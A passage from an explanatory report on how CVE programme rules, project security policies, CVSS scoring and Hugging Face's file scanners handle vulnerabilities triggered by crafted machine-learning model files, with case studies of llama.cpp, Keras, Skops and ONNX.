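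Implicit policies matter most when a project has no clear explicit one. Microsoft has no written rule on whether ONNX Runtime should withstand crafted models, but a CNA could still decide that people reasonably expect a file parser not to write outside its memory.

Reports of memory exhaustion have a weaker claim to a CVE. CNAs should not assign CVEs to brute-force attacks, such as flooding a server with traffic, though they may assign one to a failure to use common defences against such attacks. The 96-byte GGUF file that declares a 2-terabyte tensor is a borderline case. It exhausts memory, but a single 96-byte file is hardly brute force, and the loader could have compared the declared size with the size of the file.

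The rules also forbid CNAs from treating ordinary malicious code as a vulnerability, so a pickle that steals passwords doesn't get its own CVE. NVIDIA has made a related argument about AI models in general, saying that CVEs should be assigned to the frameworks and applications that use models, not to the models themselves. This makes sense for crafted files, because attackers can make any number of files that exploit one loader bug, and users can stop all of them by updating the loader. The argument gives no reason to refuse the loader a CVE, and NVIDIA itself treated the ONNX parsing bug in TensorRT as a vulnerability.

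An altered copy of a well-known model might be an exception to NVIDIA's view. The rules allow a CNA to assign a CVE ID to a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, and forbid it to refuse only because it is a machine-learning product.

Programs that contain the same faulty code share one CVE number, so a bug in llama.cpp's parser should not get a separate CVE for every program that includes the parser. But if several programs each misuse another product's feature when there was a secure way to use it, each program gets its own number. llama-cpp-python is an example because it could have rendered chat templates in Jinja's sandboxed mode.

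### First refusal and appeals

The CNA whose scope best fits a product gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. That CNA is often the supplier, as Google is for TensorFlow. llama.cpp's developers have obtained numbers through GitHub, which is also a CNA.

If a vulnerability is already public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond to a request for a CVE number. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs, must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that it does, it must direct another CNA to assign a number, again within 72 hours.

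These deadlines don't apply to a vulnerability that is still private. A reporter whose CNA finds no vulnerability has to open a dispute. If the CNA accepts there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign it a CVE number, the reporter can go straight to a CNA of last resort, which assigns numbers when no other CNA will.

MITRE has this role for a large part of the programme. It prefers requests from suppliers, but if a supplier is not a CNA and won't ask for a number, MITRE accepts a request from the person who found the flaw. It also hears disputes with CNAs that use a "bug bar", assigning numbers only to bugs above a certain level of risk. A successful complaint gets no priority over other requests in the queue.

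An appeal can take months. The 2026 post *a CVE dispute* describes one against the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who are their own CNA. They fixed a bug in the code that checks a website's certificate but considered the risk too small for a CVE. An attacker could exploit the bug only if the user connected to a hostname that is not valid on the public internet. The dispute reached the developers on 10 February, and MITRE asked for their reasons three times before ruling in their favour on 24 June.

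A dispute can also go against the supplier. In January 2026, the CVE Board, which governs the programme, discussed a case in which one CNA challenged a software supplier's CNA on behalf of a researcher. The two CNAs disagreed about whether there was a vulnerability, and the one that brought the dispute eventually published the record itself.

If people still disagree about a published record, a CNA can mark it as "disputed" and must add an explanation. The record stays in the catalogue and keeps its number. The first version of the CVE Program's dispute policy (2022) described records that start out as disputed because the original source shows a bug but people disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. That description closely fits many crashes from crafted models. The policy also said that a patch does not prove there was a vulnerability. A second version replaced it in July 2025, but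 the tag remains.

CNAs rarely use the "disputed" tag. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counts 40,480 records with 2025 numbers. In January 2026, 120 of them were disputed, and the programme had rejected another 18 after a dispute, so most disputed records survive. Some CVE Board members see permanently disputed records as a problem, while others think it helps users to see both opinions.

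### How far a project's own policy binds a CNA

A project's security policy is evidence of what it promises, but it doesn't let the developers veto a CVE. Under the CVE Program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree when a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for a supplier who says that one doesn't. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number so that people have a name for the problem. A CNA's own disclosure policy must not stop it from following these rules.

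A policy on discontinued software that accompanies the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) gives suppliers the first chance to assign a CVE number, but says that they "cannot stop the assignment" if the programme considers it appropriate.

Clear documentation can still affect whether a crash gets a CVE. CNAs should not treat an authorised user's well-documented change to a setting, such as turning off Keras's safe_mode, as a vulnerability. They may also excuse a risky default if it is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". These rules cover settings rather than file formats, but a CNA could apply the same reasoning to SavedModel, because TensorFlow's developers have told people for years that models are programs. llama.cpp's developers would have a weaker case, because they recommend a sandbox but also list the parser as covered.

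The requirement that a risk be widely known is harder to meet than the requirement to document it. The CERT Coordination Center assigned a CVE ID to the Keras Lambda flaw partly because it thought users would expect a loaded model only to make predictions, whatever the documentation said.

Some CNAs write a product's boundary into their own criteria. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, which cover software in the Erlang family of programming languages, place functions marked as internal outside the supported boundary. A runtime's developers could become a CNA and write a similar exclusion for untrusted models, though a reporter could still appeal.

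### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, needed more than a year to get their llama.cpp findings into the CVE catalogue. On 13 July 2025, they reported an overflow in llama_batch_init, a function that reserves memory for a batch of text. In October, they asked MITRE for CVE numbers for several flaws. MITRE gave them request IDs but never assigned any CVEs.

llama.cpp's developers closed the batch report on 5 January 2026 without fixing the bug. Around April, the researchers reported two flaws in the server, and the developers closed the server report about a month later, also without a fix. The researchers then went to VulnCheck, a security company that is a CNA. They say VulnCheck reserved ten numbers on 7 May, although Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) gives 1 May as the date for one of them. That record became public on 6 August.

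MITRE probably didn't miss a formal deadline. GitHub's *How to request a change to a CVE record* explains that the 72-hour limit applies to publicly known vulnerabilities, and Cyera had reported its findings privately. MITRE does not publish records for flaws that are still private. Researchers who keep a bug private to give the developers time to fix it therefore lose their best way to force a decision.

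VulnCheck could assign the CVE numbers even though the developers had closed the reports. Closing a report counts as a CNA's refusal only if the developers are themselves a CNA, and under the rules, an outside CNA need only make a reasonable effort to notify the developers.

Several of the ten flaws have nothing to do with crafted models. The table sorts them by what an attacker has to control.

| Trigger | CVE numbers | What the attacker needs |
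|---|---|---|
| Network request | CVE-2026-43631, CVE-2026-43632 | Access to a server that unloads its model when idle |
| Calling program | CVE-2026-43627 | Control of the values that a program passes to llama.cpp |
| Saved-state file | CVE-2026-43629, CVE-2026-43630 | Permission to write to the server's save folder |
| Unclear | CVE-2026-43628 | A way to trigger an underflow in the DRY sampler |
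| Possibly a model file | CVE-2026-43622, CVE-2026-43623, CVE-2026-43624, CVE-2026-43626 | Possibly a crafted GGUF file |

The server flaws occur when a request arrives just as the server is unloading its model. The server frees the memory that holds the model's vocabulary but may still use that memory to process the request. The operator must have turned on the option to unload idle models, but the flaws don't require a malicious model.

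A saved-state file, which stores llama.cpp's work on a conversation so that the server can continue it later, is not a model file either. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes how a crafted saved-state file could make the server reveal parts of its memory in its logs. The DRY sampler, which discourages a model from repeating itself, runs during text generation, so a model file is not the most obvious way to reach the sampler's bug.

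GGUF metadata was one of the three areas the Cyera researchers examined, so any flaws that need a crafted model are presumably among the last four in the table. llama.cpp's developers also appear to have fixed those four. On 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still unfixed, and Cyera published its own patches for them. The researchers name four of them: the two server flaws, the batch overflow and CVE-2026-43629. The fifth is probably the sampler bug, because the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-43628* (2026) links to Cyera's patches.

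If so, the reports that the developers left unfixed were mostly about other kinds of attack, and the advice to sandbox untrusted models doesn't explain why they closed those reports. That would also fit with their fixing CVE-2026-27940, even though it needed a crafted file.

This history comes from Cyera, and llama.cpp's developers might tell it differently. In one case, part of their reason is clear. On 7 January, the researchers reported flaws in sample code for Android apps, and the developers closed the reports the same day. They had replaced that code three weeks earlier. Tokarev and Itach consider the replacement only partly safe, but the report was about code that the project no longer shipped. (The Android flaw that they describe in detail has a different number, CVE-2026-70640, and is not one of the ten.)

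The developers could also defend their decision on llama_batch_init. An attacker has to influence values that the calling program normally chooses, so the developers could argue that the program should check those values. The server flaws are much harder to dismiss, because anyone who can send requests to the server could trigger them.

Even here, the public description goes further than the experiment. According to VulnCheck's *llama cpp b7492 b9060 use after free rce via llama server*, remote attackers can execute arbitrary code. In about one attempt in 100, Tokarev and Itach got the server to use an address they had supplied. They stopped there, and write that a full takeover would need further steps, including a way around the operating system's memory protections. Their result is still much more serious than an ordinary crash.

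### Six parser bugs, published the day they were found

On 15 May 2026, another researcher published a set of faults without first reporting them privately. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), a message to the oss-security mailing list, describes six faults in llama.cpp's C++ and Python GGUF parsers. Its timeline gives the same date for discovery and publication. Six days later, the list's archive linked no reply to the message.

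The researcher rated one fault as critical and proposed it for a CVE. A GGUF file can specify the memory alignment of its data, and the parser sets no upper limit on the value. On 32-bit systems, a very large value could cause an overflow and make the parser read from the wrong place. Most computers that run language models are 64-bit, so "critical" seems too strong.

The two faults rated high both involve excessive memory use. In one, the Python parser doesn't limit the number of dimensions in a tensor and might try to read about 32 gigabytes, while the C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions. The fault is easy to check and fix, but ONNX's developers would exclude it as resource exhaustion, while llama.cpp's policy appears to include it.

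The other three, rated medium, include two possible divisions by zero, which would normally crash the program at worst. A volunteer receiving this message would have to investigate all six claims to find out which, if any, deserved a CVE, and attackers could read the list in the meantime.

### How the same crash can score 5.5 or 6.5

Once a flaw has a CVE number, somebody has to rate its severity. The disagreement over untrusted models comes up again here, because whoever calculates the score must decide how the crafted file reaches the victim.

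CVE-2022-23565, the TensorFlow crash caused by duplicated attributes, scored 6.5. The score is for an attack over a network by someone with a low-privileged account, with no action needed from anyone else. Those conditions would fit a service that loads SavedModels uploaded by its customers.

Version 3.1 of the CVSS formula adds a figure for impact to a figure for exploitability. The impact starts from the three kinds of harm. A crash does no damage to confidentiality or integrity, which each count as 0, and serious damage to availability, which counts as 0.56:

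1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Exploitability multiplies a constant by values for a network attack (0.85), low complexity (0.77), low privileges (0.62) and no action by a user (0.85):

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

The total is 6.43 (using the unrounded figures), and the formula rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 6.5.

Now suppose that a person downloads the same SavedModel and opens it on a laptop. The attack is local (0.55), the attacker needs no account (0.85), and the user has to act (0.62). The impact is still 3.60:

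8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

The total is now 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5. The changes to privileges and user action cancel out because 0.62 and 0.85 swap places. The whole difference comes from treating the attack as local instead of network-based.

The same calculation gives the following scores for other assumptions. "Takeover" here means serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

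| How the file arrives | Crash only | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A user opens it on their own machine | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Over a network, but a user must act | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Over a network, and a server loads it automatically | 7.5 | 9.8 |

The choice of scenario can change the score by 2 points, nearly as much as the 2.3-point difference between a crash and a takeover. This explains some of the differences between the scores of GGUF flaws. Vulners' *Llama.Cpp Security Vulnerabilities* gives 8.8 for the parser bugs of early 2024. A public listing of llama.cpp's flaws gives 7.8 for CVE-2026-27940, a similar overflow in the same parser. The GGUF crash to which MITRE assigned a CVE number has a score of 7.5, as if every affected system were a server.

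The assumption about servers is sometimes correct. Ollama, a program for running language models locally, had a flaw in its GGUF loader that scored 9.1 and could leak passwords and other people's conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without logging in, and that Cyera estimated about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

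The CVSS formula can't settle whether a crafted-model crash is a vulnerability, because the person scoring it has to judge the harm first. Someone who thinks the attacker could already stop the process by using the format as intended would say the bug adds no harm. They would rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, which makes the score zero. Anyone who scores the crash at 6.5 is therefore assuming that the bug gives the attacker something new.

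### The case against giving these bugs CVEs

TensorFlow makes the most principled objection to assigning a CVE, which is that the crash crosses no security boundary. This is persuasive for a crash in a SavedModel, but not for memory corruption in a format such as GGUF or ONNX, which gives files no way to run code.

Another objection is that every CVE creates work. In *a CVE dispute*, curl's developers estimate that their library has around thirty billion installations, so each CVE they publish leads security teams worldwide to run checks and updates. The developers never see most of that work, and they think it would be irresponsible to impose it for a purely theoretical risk. llama.cpp's volunteers also spend their own time on each report.

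But the rules do not require maintainers to do all this work. An outside CNA can write the record, and a CVE does not oblige anybody to fix the bug. Refusing a CVE can also take time, as curl's developers found when they had to explain the same decision to MITRE repeatedly. According to a study reported by SecurityBrief, many maintainers would rather fix a questionable bug than contest its CVE. That is understandable, but it leaves weak entries in the catalogue with no sign that anyone disagreed.

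In a message archived by Openwall (2025), a maintainer of the telephone server Kamailio complained that bounties and the wish to "file a CVE for your CV" turn normal bugs into vulnerability reports. huntr pays for flaws in model files and in the libraries that load them, and because it is also a CNA, it can add the reports it pays for to the CVE catalogue. This gives it some reason to assign CVEs generously, but reports it has paid for, such as the one about Keras's TFSMLayer, have described real flaws. Bounties are a reason to check reports carefully, but a report's source is weak evidence of whether the bug is real.

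AI has added to the number of reports. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a rise in poor or unconfirmed submissions, including AI-assisted findings, automated scans and students' coursework. It noted that the programme "remains attestation based", meaning it relies largely on what people tell it and doesn't test every claim. MITRE blames AI for much of the strain on everyone who produced or used vulnerability data in 2026. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) records that more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its forum on the subject that July.

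GGUF parsers suit fuzzing, which can turn up many trivial crashes, and this is probably the best practical argument for setting a high bar for CVEs. But fuzzing also finds overflows that an attacker could use. A project can reduce its workload by asking for good evidence, as llama.cpp's developers do when they require a working demonstration. The CVE Board also considered asking for stronger evidence and adding a label to distinguish unconfirmed reports from disputed ones. Either would filter out bad reports without excluding every bug that needs a crafted model.

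### The case for giving them CVEs

People who maintain other software often learn about a flaw from its CVE. Cyera reported the llama_batch_init overflow to llama.cpp in July 2025, but the CVE record became public only on 6 August 2026. Red Hat opened a tracking entry that day (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-43627 llama.cpp*, 2026). Six days later, Chamberlain opened one for Fedora, a free version of Linux (Chamberlain, *CVE-2026-43627 llama-cpp*, 2026). Debian, another version of Linux, also has an entry. For more than a year after Cyera's report, these teams had no common name for the bug and may not have known about it.

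The same entries also support curl's complaint. Red Hat rated the bug high severity and linked five more entries to it, although an attacker can exploit it only by controlling what another program passes to llama.cpp. A CVE attracts attention even when a particular product is not at risk. Teams could dismiss such a CVE faster if its record clearly specified what an attacker must control. For a crafted-model bug, the record should also specify whether loading the file is enough to trigger it.

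The case for assigning a CVE is stronger when programs load files automatically. A website that converts uploaded models, or a desktop program that reads a file's metadata to show its name, may parse the file before anybody decides to open it. The advice to sandbox an untrusted model assumes that somebody makes that decision. The developers of such a product can't easily tell from a list of ordinary bug fixes that one is urgent.

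A runtime's developers could answer that these products are responsible for isolating the parser and restarting it after a crash. That is a fair answer for a simple denial of service, and ONNX's developers take a similar position when they leave memory limits to the calling program. It is much less convincing for memory corruption, because a product's developers can add a sandbox but usually can't remove the bug without a fix from the runtime's developers. They also need to know that the fix exists.

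The handling of image parser bugs also supports giving crafted-model crashes CVEs. TensorFlow's developers have published advisories for bugs in reading PNG files, and an out-of-bounds write in a GGUF parser gives an attacker much the same opportunity. They could argue that a SavedModel is different because it can do far more than an image, but that argument doesn't apply to GGUF.

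## Warnings and safety labels on model hubs

A CVE describes a flaw in a program, so it is of little help to someone deciding whether to download a particular model. That person is more likely to look at the model's page on a hub. Hugging Face scans and labels the files it hosts. The other four hubs that Digregorio and colleagues reviewed in 2025 (Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub) documented no scanning.

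### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file in every repository (the folder that holds a model's files and their history). According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scan starts each time the owner changes the repository. If any file looks unsafe, visitors see a warning, but the company does not mention blocking the download. Once the owner removes the suspicious file, the repository appears safe again.

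ClamAV looks for ordinary malware but not attacks that use pickle, so Hugging Face also has a pickle scanner. The scanner relies on the fact that a pickle can't contain its own functions. Instead, a pickle names functions that already exist on the user's computer and tells Python to call them. An attacker might name exec, which runs text as Python code, and store the malicious code as text. The scanner reads the pickle's instructions without running them and lists everything they import. The hub shows this list next to the file and highlights anything suspicious.

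Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that the hub's scanning is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking files. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can, so an attacker can look for a harmful function that nobody has listed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), which introduces the security company's own scanner, reports that it uploaded a malicious pickle that the hub's scanners did not detect. Attackers have also evaded detection. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* describes at least two such models on the hub, which linked to malicious web shells that let an attacker control a machine remotely.

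Some of Hugging Face's advice is out of date. A July 2026 copy of its page on pickles still describes safetensors as an experiment, although it is now the hub's default format. On the same page, Hugging Face suggests loading TensorFlow checkpoints instead of pickles. This avoids pickle, but TensorFlow's developers consider untrusted checkpoints unsafe too, and do not promise to treat bugs in loading them as vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's advice on signed commits is more careful. A signature shows who uploaded a file, and the company says plainly that it does not show the file is safe.

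Two outside companies also scan models on the hub. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, compares files with a published list of known threats. It also benefits from reports by huntr's bug hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian. JFrog's scanner looks for code inside a model file and tries to judge whether the code is malicious. Hugging Face says on its JFrog page that this should reduce false alarms, because code in a model file is often harmless.

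The hub shows the most severe of the scanners' verdicts. If no scanner flags the file, the hub labels it "Safe".

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Research that Digregorio and colleagues cite found 91 malicious models while monitoring the hub for three months. The two figures come from different methods and periods, but the gap suggests that most warnings concern files that could do harm but weren't made to do so.

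### Permission to run a repository's code

A model's repository can also contain ordinary Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, includes the code for many architectures, but the maker of an unusual model may have to supply its code in these files. Transformers runs that code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, which is off by default.

This permission is independent of the weight format. A repository can store its weights in safetensors, which can't carry code, and still include a Python file that reads the user's documents as soon as Transformers runs it. A "Safe" label on the weights doesn't show that the Python file is safe. The security company Socket, which has an experimental integration with Hugging Face, uses one scanner for model files and another for the accompanying code.

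The name `trust_remote_code` is much clearer than Keras's `safe_mode`, because anyone who turns the option on has typed that they trust remote code. But many model pages include it in the example that users copy, so people can easily agree without opening the Python files. Unless the user also specifies a version of the repository, the permission covers any changes the owner later makes to the code.

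### Kaggle and PyTorch Hub

Kaggle Models, the model hub on Google's data science site Kaggle, accepts public uploads and has also hosted TensorFlow Hub's models since 2023. When Digregorio and colleagues examined its documentation in August 2025, they found no mention of malware or pickle scanning. They write that the hub's security relies mostly on standard formats and on Kaggle Notebooks, which run the user's code on Kaggle's isolated machines.

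Running a stranger's model in such a notebook gives the user a kind of sandbox. A malicious SavedModel could still read any data in the notebook, but not the files on the user's laptop. The user loses this protection when they download the model and load it on the laptop.

PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub rather than storing them itself. Each model's repository provides a Python script that fetches and builds the model. PyTorch's developers list models on an official page, but the loading function accepts any public repository. It downloads the repository and runs the script without any automated scan or integrity check.

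Loading a model from PyTorch Hub runs the repository owner's Python code every time, even if the weights are only numbers, so whether the model file counts as code hardly matters there. Hugging Face separates running a repository's code from loading its weights, and asks the user before running the code.

### Eleven files and four scanners

Digregorio and colleagues tested how well Hugging Face's labels work by uploading files whose contents they knew. They had the company's permission, and the flaws involved had been public for several weeks. Each malicious file opened a command shell on the victim's machine when loaded, and the researchers did not try to disguise it.

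Three files exploited the Keras flaws that the same team had reported. Three more exploited flaws in Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for sharing models made with the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn. Like Keras, Skops describes a model in JSON. It loads untrusted types of object only after the user has reviewed and approved them. Two of the flaws let a crafted file display a harmless-looking type for approval while the loader used something else. Because of the third, Skops silently switched to a pickle-based loader when creating a description page for a model whose file was not a ZIP archive. The Skops developers have fixed all three.

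As controls, the researchers uploaded Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and with no Lambda layer. They saved each in the .keras and HDF5 formats. The malicious HDF5 control was the same file as one of the Keras exploits, so there were eleven different files.

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit, CVE-2025-1550 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
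| Keras exploit, CVE-2025-9906 | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras HDF5 exploit, CVE-2025-9905 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit, CVE-2025-54413 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit, CVE-2025-54412 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle with a .skops name, CVE-2025-54886 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
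| Harmless Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV found no issue with any of the files, and the pickle scanner classified all of them as "not a pickle", although one was a malicious pickle with a name ending in .skops. When the researchers uploaded the same file with names ending in .pt or .onnx, the scanner flagged it. The scanner was wrong to rely on the file's name, because the attacker chooses the name and Skops decided how to load the file from its contents.

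The hub labelled the two malicious .skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners could assess them and none returned a warning. The files were ZIP archives, so the pickle scanner correctly reported that they were not pickles. Protect AI had no rules for Skops but still returned "No issue", and JFrog returned "not a model" because it did not support the format. Hugging Face had created Skops and promoted it as a secure way to share models.

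A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate and easy to understand. Users could then have treated an unsupported format as a reason for caution.

The scanners also raised false alarms. Both files with a harmless Lambda layer were labeled "Unsafe", and JFrog reported that they contained malicious code, though the layers did nothing. For .keras files, Protect AI flagged the harmless layer as suspicious but reported no issue with the malicious one. A warning that the harmless files contained code would have been fair, because Keras won't load stored Lambda code unless the user turns safe mode off. But if harmless and malicious files get the same severe label, users may learn to ignore it.

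Combining scanners helped, because only Protect AI caught the exploit for CVE-2025-1550 and only JFrog caught the malicious Lambda layers. Four of the seven malicious files got an "Unsafe" label, two got "Safe" and one never got a final label. These proportions are weak evidence about the hub as a whole, because the researchers chose recent and unusual attacks, while most known malicious models there used ordinary pickles.

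Hugging Face does not appear to have changed its labels since. In July 2026 its documentation still listed the same scanners, and it explained that a file may have no malware badge because the scan is waiting, is running or has failed. It did not list an unsupported format as a possible reason. Socket's list of formats includes GGUF but not Skops. The scanning companies add new rules, though, so their scanners might do better on the same files today. Protect AI had added rules between the publication of CVE-2025-1550 and the test, which probably explains why it caught that exploit.

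### Files with no code to find

All the malicious files in the test made the loader run code that the file contained or named. A file that exploits a memory bug may not contain or name any code. The crafted GGUF files described earlier cause overflows through numbers, such as a false tensor size, so they can work without any suspicious imports for a pickle scanner to list or Python code for JFrog's scanner to analyse. The 2026 memory bug in PyTorch's restricted loader involved a checkpoint, which does contain a pickle, but a list of imports would not show a mismatch between the declared size and the data.

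A scanner can look for invalid values instead of code. For a safetensors file, it could check that each tensor's positions fall inside the file and match the tensor's shape. For an ONNX file, it could flag a negative length or a path that leads out of the model's folder. Protect AI already has a roughly similar rule, described in its *4M Models Scanned*, for archives that try to write files outside the intended folder. Such checks should raise fewer false alarms than a search for code, because legitimate software is unlikely to write a file with contradictory sizes, while many people use Lambda layers for legitimate purposes.

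To make these checks, the scanner has to parse the format, and its parser may have bugs or interpret an odd file differently from the runtime. The scanner can also detect only the kinds of error its developers have thought of. Some GGUF overflows involved several sizes that became dangerous only when llama.cpp added them together, so a scanner that checked each size separately might have missed them.

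A label on a file also can't account for the software on the user's computer. A GGUF file crafted to exploit a bug may be harmless in the current version of llama.cpp but dangerous in an older copy inside another program. The scanner's developers can flag the file for everyone if they know about the bug. Otherwise, "Safe" means only that the file matched none of the threats they were looking for.

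Digregorio and colleagues suggest that scanners should also monitor how a model behaves when it runs. This could catch an unknown exploit, but an exploit usually works only against particular versions of particular software. A scanner that loaded the file with a different version might get only an error message.

### How labels affect users

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning about how safe they felt loading shared models. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without telling them the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed responses from the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Most of the 53 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, and nine were cybersecurity specialists.

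The participants looked at four short programs that loaded a shared model, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Setting | Mean comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

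Both increases in comfort were statistically significant in Wilcoxon signed-rank tests comparing each person's two ratings. If safe_mode had made no difference, the chance of a result at least this strong would have been about 3 in a billion (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹). The evidence for weights_only was weaker but still fairly good (p = 0.0054).

It is reasonable to feel better with a protective option on, because it blocks some attacks. It is more worrying that only four of the 44 participants who weren't security specialists mentioned code execution as a concern with safe_mode on, even though the team had found several ways to run code in that mode.

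The options' names may also have influenced participants. Turning off either option allows a malicious file to run code, but 44 participants were worried about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. "safe_mode=False" looks more like a warning than "weights_only=False", which could pass for a technical detail. The researchers also suggest that participants saw a risk in having to supply the model's code themselves, which could explain why weights_only made less difference to their comfort.

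Of the 53 respondents, 39 (73.6%) said that using a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading shared models. The question mentioned the scanners, which may have encouraged this answer.

The researchers call their results indicative rather than representative. The sample was small, and the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. Participants also rated programs on a page, so the survey does not show how they would behave with a model they needed. The survey is still good evidence that a reassuring name or label can change how people judge a risk.

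### When a program turns the warning off

ONNX's developers used to offer a model hub. A programmer could call onnx.hub.load with a model's name to download the model from GitHub and load it. By default, the function used the project's official collection, but according to the ONNX guide, any repository with the right structure could serve as a hub.

If the programmer chose a different repository, the function printed a warning that the repository was "not trusted and may contain security vulnerabilities" and asked whether to continue. A setting called silent, off by default, turned off both the warning and the question. The documentation described it as a way to suppress the warning about untrusted repositories.

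This was assigned CVE-2026-28500 in March 2026. The description in NVD calls it a "security control bypass" caused by "improper logic". The advisory, which GCVE reproduces, adds that the function's integrity check could not stop an attacker who controlled the repository, because it compared the model's hash with a list in the same repository and the attacker could change both.

There is a strong case that this was not a vulnerability. The function did what its documentation described, and neither the model file nor its maker could turn on the `silent` option. A programmer had to choose an unofficial repository and then turn off the warning about it. Programs that run unattended also need a way to skip the yes-or-no prompt. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs are not to treat an authorised user's well-documented change to a setting as a vulnerability, and this looks like a clear example.

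The harm also depended on a separate flaw. According to the advisory, an attacker would gain access "if that model executes arbitrary code on load", but ONNX files are not designed to do that. The CVE description lists theft of private files as a risk only in combination with another flaw, such as one that lets a model refer to files outside its folder, and those flaws have their own CVEs.

The best counterargument is that `silent` was a misleading name for the setting. In many programs, a similar setting only reduces the number of messages on the screen. Here it also counted as consent to download from an untrusted source, and the documentation mentioned the message but not the question. Someone other than the programmer who turned it on may have run the program later, and that person would have seen no warning.

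Programmers had a reason to silence the warning. According to the ONNX source code, the function treated only the newest version of the official collection as trusted. Requesting a fixed version is normally careful, but the guide's own example, which requested a specific older version from that collection, would have triggered the warning.

CVE-2026-28500 is therefore a weak vulnerability, but it is still a design fault. The developers could have fixed it by adding a separate option whose name made the consent explicit, as `trust_remote_code` does, and by blocking the download when nobody could answer the question. Keras's July 2026 advisory treated the lack of an explicit unsafe choice as a flaw, and the `silent` option was not explicit enough to meet that standard.

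Those who rated the flaw also disagreed about its severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) gives GitHub's score of 8.6, which counts serious damage to confidentiality but none to integrity. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-103*, from a database of flaws in Python packages, counts serious damage to both and gives 9.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-28500 onnx* (2026) rates the flaw high, while Debian's *CVE-2026-28500* calls it a "Minor issue" and lists Debian's ONNX packages as still vulnerable.

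ONNX's developers removed the feature instead of renaming the setting or changing how it worked. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) lists version 1.21.0 as the first without the flaw. For a project with few maintainers, removal was probably easier than running a download service and deciding which sources to trust. But programmers who relied on the function now have to download models some other way, and an ordinary download from GitHub includes no prompt about trust.

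GitHub's description in the CVE record predates version 1.21.0, which contains the fix, and in August 2026 NVD's copy still stated that no patched version was known. Anyone who relied on that record would have thought that updating would not solve the problem.

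## What the policies mean for someone who downloads a community model

People who download a model rarely read the runtime's security policy, but it affects them because it shapes which bugs the developers treat as urgent and which they announce. To compare the policies, suppose somebody reports the same five faults to each project and asks whether they are vulnerabilities.

The table gives the most likely answers under each project's latest wording. The PyTorch column assumes weights_only is on. The ONNX column covers the ONNX library but not ONNX Runtime, for which Microsoft has no explicit rule.

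| Fault | TensorFlow | PyTorch | ONNX | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false size field causes an out-of-bounds write | No | Probably yes; text unclear | Yes | Probably yes; text unclear |
| A graph writes a file through a permitted operation | No | Does not arise, because weights_only loads no graph | Does not arise with standard operators | Does not arise, because GGUF holds no graph |
| A file demands petabytes of memory | No | Probably no | No | Text unclear |
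| A file runs Python although the safe mode is on | No safe mode | Yes in practice; text unclear | No safe mode | No safe mode |
| A user's input to a benign model causes a crash | Yes for exploitable memory corruption; unclear for a plain crash | Text unclear | No | No for a plain server crash; otherwise unclear |

Keras has no column because its developers' main promise covers only Python code that runs despite safe_mode. They fix such bypasses and accept CVEs for them, although Google's security team no longer considers safe_mode a security boundary.

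PyTorch's response to a loading bug is hard to predict because its developers now promise less protection but still fix the bugs. In October 2025 they documented the limits of `weights_only`, the restricted loading option. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the option does not guard against denial of service, and memory corruption "might still be possible". Three months later, they published an advisory for the memory bug in the restricted loader and fixed it, although they could have cited that sentence to dismiss it.

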